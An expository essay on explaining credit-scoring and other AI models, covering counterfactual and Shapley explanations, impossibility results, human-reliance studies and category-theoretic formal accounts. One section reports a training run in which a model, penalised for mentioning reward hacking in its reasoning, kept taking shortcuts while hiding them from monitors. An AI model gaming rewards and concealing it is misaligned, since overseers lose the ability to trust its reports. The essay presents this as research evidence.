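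A bank that can choose among explanations might be tempted to pick the one that causes it the least trouble. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) tested what that would mean by asking 800 people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. The application came from a real credit dataset and belonged to a woman whom the model would have accepted if she had been a man. The model used the applicant's sex for half the participants but not for the others. Each person got either no explanation, a points system that showed the whole model, a list of Shapley values, or counterfactuals about the size and length of the loan.

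When the decision was sexist, 55% of people given no explanation wrote a critical comment about it, as did 55% of those shown Shapley values but only 38% of those shown counterfactuals. People shown counterfactuals criticised the sexist decision no more often than the one that ignored sex. John-Mathews concludes that a company that tests explanations on its customers and keeps the one that provokes the fewest objections will end up with the one that best hides discrimination.

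There were only about 100 people in each group, and the result is limited evidence about counterfactuals in general. The explanations covered the size and length of the loan because an applicant can change those. The harm came from leaving sex out of the search, since "You would have got this loan if you were a man" is also a counterfactual and would have exposed the problem immediately. A regulator who wants counterfactual explanations to reveal discrimination should therefore specify which inputs they must cover, including those an applicant can't change.

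### A limit that better software cannot remove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these failures are inherent to a large class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties that both sound desirable. A method is *complete* if the numbers it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between this output and the average output, as the Shapley values did above. It is *linear* if, when the model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the number it would get from its own function alone.

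Suppose someone wants to use an input's number to decide between two hypotheses about the model near one applicant, for example that reducing her debt a little would raise her score, or that it would lower it. Call one of them the default. The test's *specificity* is the chance that it keeps the default when the default is true, and its *sensitivity* is the chance that it rejects the default when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any test based only on its numbers,

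specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

In the worst case, the explanation is no better than a coin toss, which also reaches this limit because its specificity and sensitivity are both 1/2.

We can see why from a model that scores people only on how much they owe. With a single input, completeness requires the contribution assigned to debt to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If our applicant owes 14,000 and scores 40, and the average is 60, debt gets −20. Two models could both fit these numbers even if paying off 1,000 would raise her score to 45 in one and lower it to 35 in the other, because the scores of people with very different debts could keep the average at 60. Debt would get −20 in both. She would learn that her score is below average, which she could have worked out herself, but not whether to pay off the 1,000.

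In their general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour near the applicant and any number, and construct a model that has both by adjusting what the model does far away from her. This requires inputs that can take more than a few values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the toy lender's yes-or-no facts. It also requires a kind of model that is flexible enough to allow the adjustment, as ordinary neural networks are.

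The worst case may not be typical, so they also tested real networks. They trained ten on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested how well explanation methods could be used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the input mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. On images, every method was close to guessing.

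They propose choosing the exact question first, then running the model enough times to answer it. For ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a small change to the inputs noticeably affects the output, without false alarms, provided the output does not change too abruptly. A bank could complete that many runs overnight, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and an image may have millions of inputs.

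Shapley values are a sensible way to divide up a difference from the average. But refused applicants mostly want to know what would have changed the decision, and a bank should find that out by changing the inputs and checking whether the decision changes.

### Do explanations help the people who get them?

Even a faithful explanation may not help people make better decisions. In large experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York flat prices with a model's help. Some participants saw a simple formula with two inputs and all its workings, while others saw a black box or a formula with more inputs. Those with the simple formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but no better at judging when to follow them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing the model's big mistakes on unusual flats, probably because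 they had too much to look at.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found something similar that year. They paired people with an AI system about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, right or wrong, and the pairs did no better than when people saw only the answer and the system's confidence in it.

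Newer studies mostly agree. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on visual reasoning puzzles. Those working alone got 24.6% right, while those with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from seeing the AI's answer, with no statistical evidence that explanations, heat maps or probabilities added anything. Participants were much better at agreeing with the AI's correct answers than at recovering from its wrong ones.

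Language models can now write fluent explanations for other systems' predictions, but these may make matters worse. A persuasive explanation gives a loan officer a reason to agree with a prediction without giving her a way to check it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. The explanations did not improve average accuracy, but they increased reliance on the predictions, at least as much when the predictions were wrong as when they were right.

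In some studies, however, explanations did help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies and found that explanations helped people detect deceptive texts. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, apparently because most people can already do that and the explanations contained little they didn't know. In two experiments with domain experts, *Knowing (Not) to Know* found that an explanation of an AI's general logic helped the experts judge their own ability, and they then handed more tasks to the AI and chose better which ones to hand over. In a pair of studies described in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), showing people similar past cases was the only kind of explanation that improved their overall performance; highlighting important inputs did not.

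The largest synthesis, Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles and suggests that the benefit is modest. People who got AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who got advice alone (7,706 participants). The second comparison is the relevant one here because it isolates the effect of the explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, which is a reason to be cautious about the result for similar past cases.

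Averages like this can hide a condition that matters a lot. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked again at 74 studies and asked whether participants had learned the right answer after each case. Most hadn't. The measure was how well a person and an AI did together compared with whichever of them was better alone, in standard deviations:

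| | Effect | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 | 24 |

The positive figure is uncertain. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. The explanation is still plausible, because people can learn when to distrust a system only if they find out when it was wrong.

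A loan officer may learn a year later that a borrower has defaulted, but she never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations are unlikely to make her better at catching wrongful refusals, at least without special training on cases with known outcomes. That weakens the common assumption that human reviewers will catch a model's mistakes if they are given explanations. Applicants still have a claim to an explanation, because they want it to contest a decision.

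### When the model writes its own explanation

Current language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. If a bank used one to assess our applicant, the model might write that she has a steady income but high debt and no home, so the bank should refuse her. The model produces this text itself, whereas a Shapley value comes from a separate method. The answer can depend on the text, because the model takes in what it has already written as it continues. The text is also in plain English, so people can read it without training.

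The text a model writes to explain its answer is itself an output, and the model's internal calculations can affect the answer without leaving any trace in that text. The model could also have used the applicant's part of town without writing that down, so an auditor would still have to change the part of town and run the model again to see whether the answer changes.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning diverge from its behaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a good grade without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Training therefore penalised the model for writing about reward hacking as well as for doing it.

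During training, references to shortcuts in a model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have missed a growing share of its shortcuts and thought that it was behaving much better.

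This small run was not part of any released model, and a single run is weak evidence for an exact rate. But in a similar Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The result also suggests that written reasoning can be informative. Before the penalty took effect, the model mentioned almost nine shortcuts in ten, more than most post-hoc methods could have revealed. But the value of written reasoning depends on how the company trained the model, which an applicant or a court cannot see. A bank would have an obvious motive to train its model to write reasoning that sounds fair, and this training could well teach the model to leave things out. A court that relied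 on written reasoning would therefore need the training records too.

### Rudin's alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use intrinsically interpretable models instead. Her central argument is that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, making the black box unnecessary, while any other explanation is wrong about some cases. The people in those cases get a false account of a decision that may have denied them a loan or their freedom.

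The toy lender illustrates the first half, since its short decision tree can replace the three-weight model. For the second half, suppose a large bank explains its model with a simple surrogate that agrees with it in 95% of refusals. If the bank refuses 10,000 people a year, 500 of them will get an explanation that, read properly, implies the bank should have approved them.

The dilemma is a strong objection to explanations of a whole model but a weaker one to explanations of a single decision. "You would have got the loan with less debt" can be exactly true of an applicant even though it could never replace the model. A bank that uses an opaque model could give every applicant true statements like this, and Bilodeau and colleagues show how to get them. But the bank could not give applicants the general rule, which they need to see whether it treated them like everyone else.

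Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. One of her main examples is criminal justice, where a few rules about age and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, take up her argument and agree that interpretable models match the best black boxes in many cases. If so, a bank may lose no accuracy by choosing an interpretable model.

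Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that "many cases" does not mean all cases. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as income, age or past offences. A photograph of a mole consists of pixels, which mean nothing individually. Nobody has a short decision tree that diagnoses melanoma from those pixels as well as a large neural network can. The same goes for language. In such cases, defenders would rather use the more accurate model and explain it as well as they can.

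That is a fair reply about the choice of model, but it gives the explanations only limited support. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, some attribution methods sometimes worked on tabular data, where an interpretable model is often available anyway. On images, where the case for a black box is strongest, all of the methods performed close to guessing. The experiments tested single pixels, whereas doctors look at whole regions of a heat map, so the methods may be somewhat better in practice than the results suggest. Still, a hospital that chooses an opaque model for its accuracy should treat a heat map only as a lead for further investigation.

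## Why propose a formal account of the model itself?

Most post-hoc methods study a model from outside. Some researchers would instead start from the inside, with a *formal account of the model*, which is a mathematical description of its parts, how they connect and what each one computes. The toy lender multiplies three inputs by their weights, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, so its formal account fits on one line. It approves when 1.25 × I + 1 × D + 0.75 × H is at least 2.

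That line still contains the misleading weights, so it is fair to ask what a more careful description could achieve. Researchers have given several arguments for one, which don't all support the same conclusion.

### A game for explaining predictions

Floridi, whose committee proposed explicability, has worked on a formal framework himself. In 2021 he and David Watson described an "explanation game" with two players. Alice wants to know why a model produced a particular output, and Bob helps her. Bob can run the model as often as he likes, but he doesn't look inside it. A round goes roughly like this:

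1. Alice names the output she expected or wanted instead, the terms in which she wants the explanation, the causes she suspects and the choices she faces.
2. Bob translates the model's inputs into her terms and fits a simple model, such as a short list of if-then rules, to the original model's behaviour near her case.
3. Alice asks what the output would have been if things had been different, until she can answer such questions herself.
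4. They score the explanation, and can play again with different terms.

An explanation gets three scores. Accuracy depends on how often Bob's simple model gets the original model wrong. Simplicity depends on how often Alice gets Bob's model wrong, so it measures what she has understood rather than how short the explanation is. Relevance is how well she can expect to do if she makes the best choice given the explanation.

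A longer list of rules may match the model better but be harder for Alice to follow. Watson and Floridi therefore look for explanations that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. They argue that the players will almost surely find some in each round if Alice is perfectly rational, her questions have unique answers and the players' own models are not too flexible. Even the best explanations in a round may not be good enough for her.

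The third score is the most original. Watson and Floridi imagine a bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy and refuses Alice, a poor black woman. "We lend to wealthy people" correctly describes the bank's treatment of three of the four possible groups, and so does "we lend to white people". The two explanations are equally accurate and equally simple, but Alice could learn only from the second that she might have grounds to sue. Watson and Floridi knew of no explanation method that took such interests into account.

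Watson and Floridi's game formalises explanations of predictions and treats the original model only as something Bob can query. Later frameworks formalise the model itself. Watson and Floridi give a reason to be wary of doing so, similar to the one Gilpin and colleagues gave. If Bob wrote out a large network's complete formula, his answer would be perfectly accurate but useless to Alice.

### One word, several meanings

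Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, argue that research on explanations has badly posed questions and cluttered classifications of methods because nobody has defined "explanation" precisely.

Existing definitions of explanation differ. *XAI Handbook* (2021) lists several, including an "interpretable approximation" of the original model and a collection of features that contributed to an output. Its own first attempt is "the process of describing one or more facts". Suppose three vendors offer to explain the toy lender's refusals. One supplies the short decision tree, another a list that reads "debt, home", and the third a note that the system compares each applicant's total with a pass mark. Each meets one of these definitions, so all three vendors can advertise explanations, and the bank can't compare their products.

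Barbiero and colleagues define an explanation as a set of well-formed sentences in a stated language, or an interpretation under which such sentences are true. This would at least make each vendor specify its language. But the definition is too broad, because it doesn't require the sentences to be true of the model. "The lender refuses everyone with high debt" would count as an explanation because it is well-formed, even though it is false, since the lender approves indebted homeowners with a steady income.

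A shared definition helps people compare claims only if it includes a standard such as faithfulness. Merry and colleagues' plain-English definition includes one, accuracy. The need to compare claims is therefore a good argument for clear definitions, but a weak one for using advanced mathematics or for describing the model itself.

### A verdict that an outsider can check

A vendor that calls its model interpretable has an interest in having that claim accepted. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier proposals, including Watson and Floridi's, give no formal way to verify such a claim. This is slightly unfair to Watson and Floridi, whose explanation game scores explanations, but the game doesn't determine whether the model itself is interpretable.

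One obvious test is whether a person can predict what the model will do, but even small inputs can have too many possible values to check. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give the example of a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels. There are 2 to the power of 100 such images, or about 10 to the power of 30. They wrongly write that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10 to the power of 80. Checking every image is still impractical, since a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

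An exact description of a model can make claims about it much easier to check. Suppose the bank claims that nobody gets a loan without a steady income. An auditor who can only run the toy model has to try all four cases in which I is 0. An auditor who has the formula can see that the highest possible total without a steady income is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, which is below the pass mark. With thirty yes-or-no facts, the first auditor would need more than 500 million runs, while the second would still need only one sum if the model had the same form.

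This is probably the best of the arguments, and the closest to what explicability requires. The court in Vienna, which did not build the system, has to find out whether Dun & Bradstreet's explanation is true. But the argument works only if the auditor knows that the formula belongs to the model the bank actually runs, and if the model's structure allows such shortcuts. The toy lender's structure does, but a large neural network's may not.

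### Explanations that combine

Companies often assemble a system from parts that different people built. Suppose a credit agency tells a bank only whether an applicant has "security", which means low debt or a home, and the bank approves applicants who have security and a steady income. The bank can tell a refused applicant with a steady income that security would have got her the loan, and the agency can tell her that low debt or a home would have given her security. She can combine the two explanations and correctly conclude that, in the whole system, low debt or a home would have got her the loan.

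Shapley values don't combine in this way. If each fact is true of half the applicants, as before, the bank's part of the system gives +3/16 to income and −9/16 to security. The agency's part divides the credit for security equally between debt and home ownership. The results differ from those for the whole system:

| | Income | Debt | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the whole system | +0.208 | −0.292 | −0.292 |
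| Values combined from the two parts | +0.188 | −0.281 | −0.281 |

The gap is small here, but the bank and the agency could each apply the method correctly and still contradict an auditor who applied it to the whole system.

This is a reason to want explanations that follow the way a model is put together, as Barbiero and colleagues do in their 2026 paper. The explanations of the parts also have to be very accurate. If a system has ten parts in a row, and each part's explanation is right 95% of the time with independent errors, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

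A description whose parts combine exactly at every level can still use the wrong parts if they mean nothing to anyone. The toy model's three multiplications, for example, combine exactly into its total, but they also make debt look more important than home ownership.

### Knowing what the model is

To explain a model, people need to know what it does with its inputs, and published descriptions often leave this unclear. A model's *architecture* is the general form of the function it computes, which engineers choose before training. Most current language models use the best-known architecture, the transformer, which the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced. Abbott (2024), in *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, examined that paper's diagrams and equations and found that they omit facts a reader needs.

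The transformer's central operation is *attention*, which lets each word in a text draw on information from others. Each word that needs information has a list of numbers called a query, and each word that can supply it has a key and a value. The formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = SoftMax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here QKᵀ is a table of scores with one row for each query and one column for each key, and d is the length of a key. SoftMax makes all the scores positive and scales them so that they add up to 1, and the model then uses them as weights to average the values. But the formula doesn't specify whether the weights add up to 1 along each row or down each column. Suppose the table looks like this once the scores are positive:

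| | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 1 |

If SoftMax works along the rows, the weights for query 1 are 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1, as the weights in an average should. If it works down the columns, they are 3/4 and 1/2, which add up to 1.25. The first reading is intended, but a programmer has to know that already or work it out.

Abbott also found that neither the diagrams nor the equations make clear that there can be more keys and values than queries, although this is how a transformer can take in outside material of any length. The letters Q, K and V also change meaning between diagrams. In one they are three separate inputs, while in another they are, at some points in the model, copies of the same data. Adding labels to the original drawings wouldn't fix these problems, because the drawings leave out the necessary information.

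In Abbott's neural circuit diagrams, wires show each axis of the data, such as the queries or the keys, and each operation sits on the wires it acts on, so a reader can see that SoftMax runs across the keys. Sequential steps go from left to right, and parallel steps are stacked vertically. The diagrams show both the axes and the copying and discarding of data, while earlier mathematical diagrams could show only one or the other. Each highlighted section corresponds to a module of code, so programmers can check the diagram against the code. The method covers only models that process data in a sequence of steps, without branching or recursion.

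Abbott cites *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) to support the case for better descriptions. Raff tried to reimplement the methods in 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code. A paper normally counted as reproduced if Raff's own code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. Raff reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%, and succeeded less often with papers that had more equations per page.

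This shows that papers often leave out something important, but it is weaker evidence that diagrams would help. Figures that illustrated a paper's idea made no significant difference to Raff's success. Abbott could reply that those figures were imprecise. But Raff also did better than expected with deep learning papers, the kind Abbott wants to improve, though Raff warns against reading much into differences between topics. Raff remembered failing because of unclear notation, but also because of missing steps and missing training settings, and a diagram of the architecture wouldn't normally include the settings. The best single predictor was whether the authors answered questions. Raff succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and with one of the 24 whose authors didn't. All of this comes from one person's attempts, mostly at papers useful for a software library Raff was writing.

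*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) ties diagrams to code even more closely, with a notation adapted from one that Roger Penrose developed for physics. Each circle represents an array of numbers and has one "leg" for each axis. To combine two arrays, a designer joins the legs that have the same label. Joining them multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, which removes the shared axis.

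Suppose the toy lender scores all eight kinds of applicant at once. The facts (X) have a leg b for the applicant and a leg i for the fact, while the weights (w) have only a leg i. Joining the two i legs leaves b, so the result is one total per applicant. In the neural network library PyTorch, this is `einsum('bi,i->b', X, w)`. The letters before the arrow are the input legs, and the letter after it is the leg that remains. A flowchart with a box marked "weighted sum" wouldn't show whether the program adds across facts or across applicants.

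Barbiero's main example is Steerling-8B, which he describes as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. He diagrams its key components and translates them into 33 lines of code. Part of the model detects concepts that people can recognise and computes what they contribute to its internal numbers. One line subtracts that contribution and the next adds it back, so in this code detecting the concepts doesn't affect the output unless someone changes them in between. This matters to anyone who wants to explain an output by listing the detected concepts, but a flowchart with an arrow from "concepts" to "output" would hide it.

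The notation is exact for multiplying and adding, but it needs special symbols for steps such as the lender's comparison with a pass mark, and diagrams of full-scale models are too big to print. An architecture also doesn't determine the decision rule, since lenders that share one can still make very different decisions if their pass marks differ. To explain a model, people need to know both its architecture and what it learned.

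### Can interpretability have a definition?

Some researchers doubt that anyone can define interpretability mathematically. According to Barbiero and colleagues, Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) states that there is "no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". *Interpretability*, a chapter of another textbook, says only that such a definition is difficult.

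The usual reason to doubt a formal account of the model is that interpretability depends on the person and the task. Kim (2021), in *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, doubts that anyone will find a single model of explanation that is best regardless of context. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) quotes a similar view that no text or diagram is an explanation in itself.

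A definition can depend on a person and still be exact. In their 2025 paper, Barbiero and colleagues call a model interpretable *for a user* if the user's own reasoning, once the inputs are in familiar terms, always reaches the same result as the model. They also allow degrees of interpretability. A loan officer who remembers only that income matters, and expects everyone with a steady income to get a loan, will predict seven of the toy lender's eight decisions correctly, missing only our refused applicant. A colleague with the decision tree will get all eight right, so the model is fully interpretable for the colleague but only partly interpretable for the officer.

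This reply works, but someone still has to describe the user. Barbiero and colleagues take the properties of the user's reasoning as given in their 2026 paper, and nobody has a mathematical description of how a loan applicant thinks. The 2025 paper also grants that any function is interpretable in principle, given the right translation and the right user, so calling a model interpretable without naming the user conveys almost nothing. Murphy seems to be right that no definition will give one verdict for everybody, but that doesn't mean each verdict has to be vague.

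Part of the question may not depend on the user. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. "Low debt would have changed the decision" is true of the toy lender whoever reads it. A court deciding whether a company has told the truth could first check whether its explanation fits the model, and leave the harder question of what applicants understand until later.

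### Ethics, law or science

Not all of these authors are trying to make AI explicable, and their stated reasons vary a lot.

| Work | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| Watson and Floridi's explanation game | Fairness and policymakers' calls for explainability, but also finding faults in models and making scientific discoveries |
| Barbiero and colleagues (2023) | Ethical and legal concerns about the safe use of AI, and a better organised field of research |
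| Abbott (2024) | Clearer communication, programming and analysis, with brief mentions of ethics |
| Barbiero and colleagues (2025) | Better design of interpretable models, which people already use to comply with legal standards |
| Barbiero and colleagues (2026) | Testable definitions, and a way to verify compliance with safety standards and regulations |
| Barbiero (2026) | Designing, comparing and reproducing architectures |

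The claim about verifying compliance is the boldest in the table. The paper's main text doesn't apply the framework to any particular regulation, and applying it to credit decisions would be hard until a regulator chose a technical standard. A formal account could then help an auditor check whether a bank had met that standard.

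## How can a model's structure be given a meaning people understand?

An engineer and a loan officer could both describe the toy lender correctly in different terms. The engineer would talk about multiplications and a pass mark, while the officer might say that applicants need a steady income and financial reserves. An explanation of how the model works has to connect these two descriptions. Several research groups have tried to define that connection with category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine.

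### Boxes and wires

A *category* consists of objects and processes. For an AI model, an object is a kind of data, such as a yes-or-no fact, and a process turns one kind of data into another. If process f outputs the kind of data that process g takes in, the category also contains the combined process "f, then g", which mathematicians write as g ∘ f. When three processes run one after another, the result is the same whichever two we combine first. Every object has a process that leaves it unchanged.

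The categories that researchers use for AI models also let processes run side by side. A *string diagram* shows each process as a box and each object as a wire. Joining one box's output wire to another's input puts them in sequence, and placing boxes next to each other puts them in parallel. A wire can also split to copy data or end to discard it. These diagrams have an exact mathematical meaning, though they look informal, and Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compare them to electrical circuit diagrams.

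The lender's rule, I and (D or H), needs two boxes:

- The first box takes in D and H and outputs W = D or H, which is 1 if the applicant has low debt, a home or both.
- The second box takes in I and W and outputs the decision, Y = I and W, which is 1 only if both are 1.

The income wire runs alongside the first box without entering it. W captures what low debt and a home have in common for this lender. A person might read it as "has a financial cushion", though a cushion isn't listed on the application form.

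A *functor* is a map from one category to another that preserves composition. It assigns an object to each object and a process to each process, in such a way that

F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f).

In other words, mapping the parts and then joining the results gives the same answer as joining the parts and then mapping the whole. People who explain a system one part at a time usually assume their explanations have this property, but Shapley values, for example, don't.

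### Explanations as sentences

Barbiero and colleagues (2023) define an explanation as a set of well-formed sentences or an interpretation that makes them true. The sentences are built from a vocabulary, which for the lender could be I, D and H, plus the words "and", "or" and "not". The sentence "I and (D or H)" is then what they call a *syntactic* explanation of an approval. A table showing whether this sentence is true for each of the eight kinds of applicant is a *semantic* explanation.

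Some explanations that look very different are therefore equivalent. A heat map assigns a relevance score to each pixel, and LIME assigns one to each fact. If there are as many pixels as facts, the two can express exactly the same things. Showing one as a picture and the other as a bar chart may affect what people understand, but it doesn't add any content.

Barbiero and colleagues also draw the training process as a diagram. One box takes in data and parameters and outputs a prediction and an explanation. Another compares the prediction with the right answer and sends new parameters back to the first box. The usual categories of explanation method then depend on how the boxes are connected. In an intrinsically interpretable model, the same box produces the prediction and the explanation. A post-hoc explainer is a separate box that takes in a trained model's inputs and outputs, and it is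 "model-agnostic" if it doesn't also take in the model's parameters.

This is a tidy way to classify methods, but the paper contains no experiments, and its definition still allows false explanations. Some of the same researchers later worked on that problem in *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025). They studied when yes-or-no rules can correctly describe a model that works with degrees.

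They give a small example of how this can go wrong, which can easily be adapted to a credit decision. Suppose a credit agency gives a security score of 0.2 to people with neither low debt nor a home, and 1 to everyone else. A bank approves anyone whose score is above 0. To get yes-or-no rules, someone rounds every score to 0 or 1. The agency's rule becomes "people with neither low debt nor a home have no security", and the bank's becomes "people with no security get no loan". Together these rules imply that the bank refuses people with neither low debt nor a home, but it actually approves everyone, because 0.2 is above 0.

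Rounding is therefore not a functor here. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that it becomes one if, for every part of the system, rounding the inputs first never changes the rounded output. The bank's part fails this test because it turns 0.2 into a yes but the rounded score of 0 into a no. Engineers could repair such a part by giving it an extra input or changing some of its outputs. However, they also prove that any repair method that leaves unchanged the parts that already pass will fail to preserve composition in some cases.

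The paper's solution is to repair the parts before combining them. This reduced contradictory and unfaithful explanations on a synthetic benchmark built from logical operators. The benchmark is only a proof of concept. The resulting rules also describe the repaired parts, which may not behave exactly like the system the bank runs.

### Wiring, functions and human terms

Tull and colleagues, who work at the quantum computing company Quantinuum, separate a model's wiring from the functions that its parts carry out. Their *compositional model* consists of:

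- a list of named wires and boxes, with any equations that they must satisfy
- a *structure category*, which contains every diagram that someone could build from those wires and boxes
- a *semantics category*, which contains actual processes, such as mathematical functions
- a functor from the structure category to the semantics category, which assigns a kind of data to each wire and a process to each box

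Usually a single diagram is enough to specify all the wires and boxes. The lender's diagram has wires I, D, H, W and Y and two boxes, which we can call "cushion" and "decision". The functor assigns the set {0, 1} to every wire, the function "or" to the cushion box and "and" to the decision box. Because a functor preserves composition, these choices also determine what the whole diagram computes.

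A different functor gives a lender with the same wiring but different rules. Applicants need all three facts if both boxes carry out "and", but only one if both carry out "or". The semantics category could also contain random processes instead of functions, in which case the cushion box might recognise a cushion only 90% of the time. Tull and colleagues can also describe quantum models this way, by choosing a category of quantum processes.

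An *interpretation* makes the wires and functions meaningful to a loan officer by mapping parts of the model to "human-friendly" terms. The *abstract interpretation* covers the structure, for example by reading the wire W as "financial cushion". The *concrete interpretation* covers the data and functions, for example by reading W = 1 as "has a cushion". The concrete interpretation must specify the wire as well as the value, because 1 means "low debt" on one wire and "owns a home" on another.

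The two interpretations must agree wherever both apply. Interpreting the cushion box directly should give the same human term as looking up the function that the box carries out and interpreting that function. Mathematicians say a diagram *commutes* when every route from one point to another gives the same result.

Both interpretations can be partial, since some parts of a model may mean nothing to anyone. Tull and colleagues call a model *compositionally interpretable* if all its wires and boxes have an interpretation. They admit that this definition is not fully formal, because they leave whoever needs the explanation to decide what makes a term human-friendly. So the mathematics can show that a label is used consistently, but not that an applicant would understand it.

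### Why decision trees qualify and transformers usually don't

A decision tree's structure is easy to interpret. Each box in its diagram represents a question, such as whether the applicant has a steady income, and people already understand the question and its possible answers. In a linear model, each box multiplies an input by a weight, which people read as the strength of the association between that input and the output. Both diagrams consist of the parts people would normally use to explain the model.

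A transformer also has a string diagram, with boxes for its attention heads and for the layers that process their results. The input words and the predicted word have meanings, but the queries, keys and values in between have none by default.

Researchers sometimes find that an attention head responds to a feature of grammar, which gives that component at least an abstract interpretation. In 2024, Tull and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could interpret a whole network this way. They argued that a network need not use human concepts, and that some training methods encourage it to spread each concept over many parts. This is a prediction about what training produces, and their mathematics does not rule out a fully interpreted transformer.

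Tull and colleagues also treat size as a separate issue. On their definition, a list of a million rules is compositionally interpretable as long as every rule means something, although a person might need software to trace a decision. Applicants will probably side with Lipton, who denied that very deep decision trees are interpretable, because an explanation they can't follow is of little use to them, even if each line is clear.

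The toy lender's three-weight model also has a complete interpretation. Its inputs have meanings, each weight measures how much a fact adds to the total, and the last box compares the total with the pass mark. Every label is true of its part, but the diagram makes debt look more important than home ownership. The two-box diagram gives the same eight decisions without giving that impression. So a complete interpretation isn't enough, and the choice of diagram matters too.

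### Three ways to explain a decision with a diagram

The simplest explanations come from missing wires. If no path leads from an input to an output, the input cannot influence that output. In the two-box diagram, no path leads from I to W, so an applicant's income does not affect whether she has a cushion.

We can prove this by keeping a copy of W and throwing away the decision Y. If nobody uses the output of the decision box, we can delete the box and throw away its inputs instead. This leaves the cushion box, with D and H going in and W coming out, and an income wire that leads nowhere.

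A bank could use an argument like this to prove that its model ignores the applicant's part of town. This proof would be stronger evidence than a test on pairs of applications, because it would cover every possible application. The model could still discriminate indirectly if it uses home ownership, since few people in some parts of town may own their homes. The argument also works only for a model with some wires missing. In a typical neural network, every input has a path to every output, so the diagram can't show that the model ignores any input.

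Another method, *diagram surgery*, changes part of the diagram and compares the results. An ordinary counterfactual explanation changes only the inputs, but surgery can also change what happens inside the model. For the refused applicant (I=1, D=0, H=0), we can cut the wire W and set it to 1. The lender then approves her, whatever her debt and housing. This explains why she has two separate counterfactuals, because low debt and a home would each have helped her by giving her a cushion.

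Tull and colleagues illustrate surgery with a language model that has a wire for each person in a text. In the text, Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire, and the model's output is that Bob is employed. No path leads from Claire to Bob, so someone explaining this output can ignore her. They can then replace "hired" with "fired" to check that the output changes.

Surgery shows what would happen in the model, which may differ from what would happen in the world. Tull and colleagues imagine a bank that tells an applicant he would have got a loan with a higher salary and two pets. This could be true of the bank's model, but buying pets wouldn't make him more likely to repay. A person's circumstances also tend to change together. According to the two-box diagram, an indebted homeowner without a steady income would get a loan if she found a steady job. But if she had to sell her home to move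 for the job and was still in debt afterwards, the lender would refuse her again.

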